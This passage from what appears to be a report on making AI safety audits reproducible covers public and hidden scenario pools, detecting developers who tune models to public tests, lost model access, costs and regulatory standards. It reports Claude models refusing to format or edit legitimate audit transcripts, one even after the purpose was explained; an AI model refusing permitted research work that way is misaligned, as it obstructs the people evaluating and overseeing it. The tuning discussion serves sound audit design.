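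Models are harder to tune to secret scenarios, but outsiders can't check whether those scenarios are fair. Combining public and secret scenarios seems better than using either alone. An audit organization could write a large pool of scenarios, publish a random half, and keep the rest for later audits. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden half at the start and release those scenarios after using them. Outsiders could then check that the organization hadn't changed them.

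Comparing the two halves can also reveal tuning. If a model does much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, and other models don't, its developer has probably fitted it to the public set. With 100 scenarios in each half, one rollout per scenario and the invented variance components, the difference for one model has a standard error of 0.29 points. The audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 0.8 points, but would often miss a smaller one.

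### Obstacles for outsiders

Outsiders who follow this protocol can still lose access to the target model. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. Fable 5 returned in July, as paddo notes, but with the rerouting of difficult tasks described above. An audit with runs before and after the suspension might have combined results from two different systems. Souly and colleagues lost access to their preview of Claude Opus 4.5 before one comparison and used the released version instead. The substitution is reasonable because they had seen similar results from the two versions on related measures, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests on the preview.

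The lack of control over sampling seeds is less serious. Outsiders can't expect to get the same transcripts, but they can check whether the averages and the spread between rollouts match within the expected error. They can compare the spread only if the original audit repeated some scenarios and published the results.

Models may also refuse to help with the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some of Souly and colleagues' scenario descriptions because the research involved deception. In another case, it agreed to edit transcripts only after a researcher explained the purpose in writing, and the Opus preview refused even then. Providers can also cut off access. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's access key after he sent it questions from a test of dangerous biological knowledge. He found no sign that this had altered the results he already had, but losing access could have ended an audit halfway.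 Researchers can reduce the risk by arranging access beforehand and naming a substitute auditor in the plan. They should report blocked conversations as missing data rather than count them as safe.

Cost depends heavily on the length of the conversations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose all the models in an audit cost this much, each conversation has 30 exchanges, and the auditor and target each write 500 tokens per exchange. At every exchange both models have to process the whole conversation again. Without discounts for repeated input, the costs are roughly:

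| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Target, one conversation | $4.20 |
| Auditor, one conversation | $4.10 |
| Three graders, one conversation | $0.80 |
| 362 conversations, as in Petri 2.0 | $3,300 |
| Rescoring 362 stored transcripts with three graders | $300 |

Doubling the length of each conversation to 60 exchanges would more than triple the cost. Discounts for repeated input would lower all the conversation costs, and cheaper auditors and graders would also reduce the total. Even at full price, most researchers can afford to rescore existing transcripts, which is a strong reason to publish them.

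### Official requirements

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic's system card lists it among the rules that the company's compliance framework covers. Under the code, evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks should be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Reruns under varied conditions count as evidence of internal validity, and successful reproduction by independent third parties counts as evidence of reproducibility. The code sets no minimum number of reruns and no limit on the variation between them, so two developers could both follow it and publish intervals that cover different sources of error.

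ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, has stricter requirements for records. They must be detailed enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Laboratories must also evaluate their measurement uncertainty. The standard isn't specific to AI and doesn't cover auditor or grader models, so an audit organization that adopted it would still have to decide which scenarios, auditors and graders its uncertainty estimates should cover.
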